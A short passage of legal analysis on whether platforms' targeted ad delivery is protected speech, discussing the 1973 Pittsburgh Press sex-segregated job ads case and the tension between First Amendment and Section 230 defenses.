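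An older case also counts against the platforms. In 1973, the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the *Pittsburgh Press* from printing job ads in columns labeled by sex. The newspaper argued that the layout was an editorial judgment, but the court held that the First Amendment did not protect the ads because they were commercial and promoted illegal hiring discrimination. A platform could distinguish that case by pointing out that the columns openly labeled some jobs as men's, while its own delivery conveys nothing to users. That argument would weaken a claim based on the advertising bans, but it would also weaken the free-speech defense, since it is hard to say what a platform expresses by not showing a woman an ad she doesn't know exists.

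The free-speech defense also fits badly with Section 230. Meta has to say that the case is about information from other people to use Section 230, but that its selection is its own expression to use the First Amendment. The appeals court in the TikTok case relied on this conflict, reasoning that Section 230 covers only the speech of others and so does not protect an algorithm's recommendations if they are the platform's own speech.
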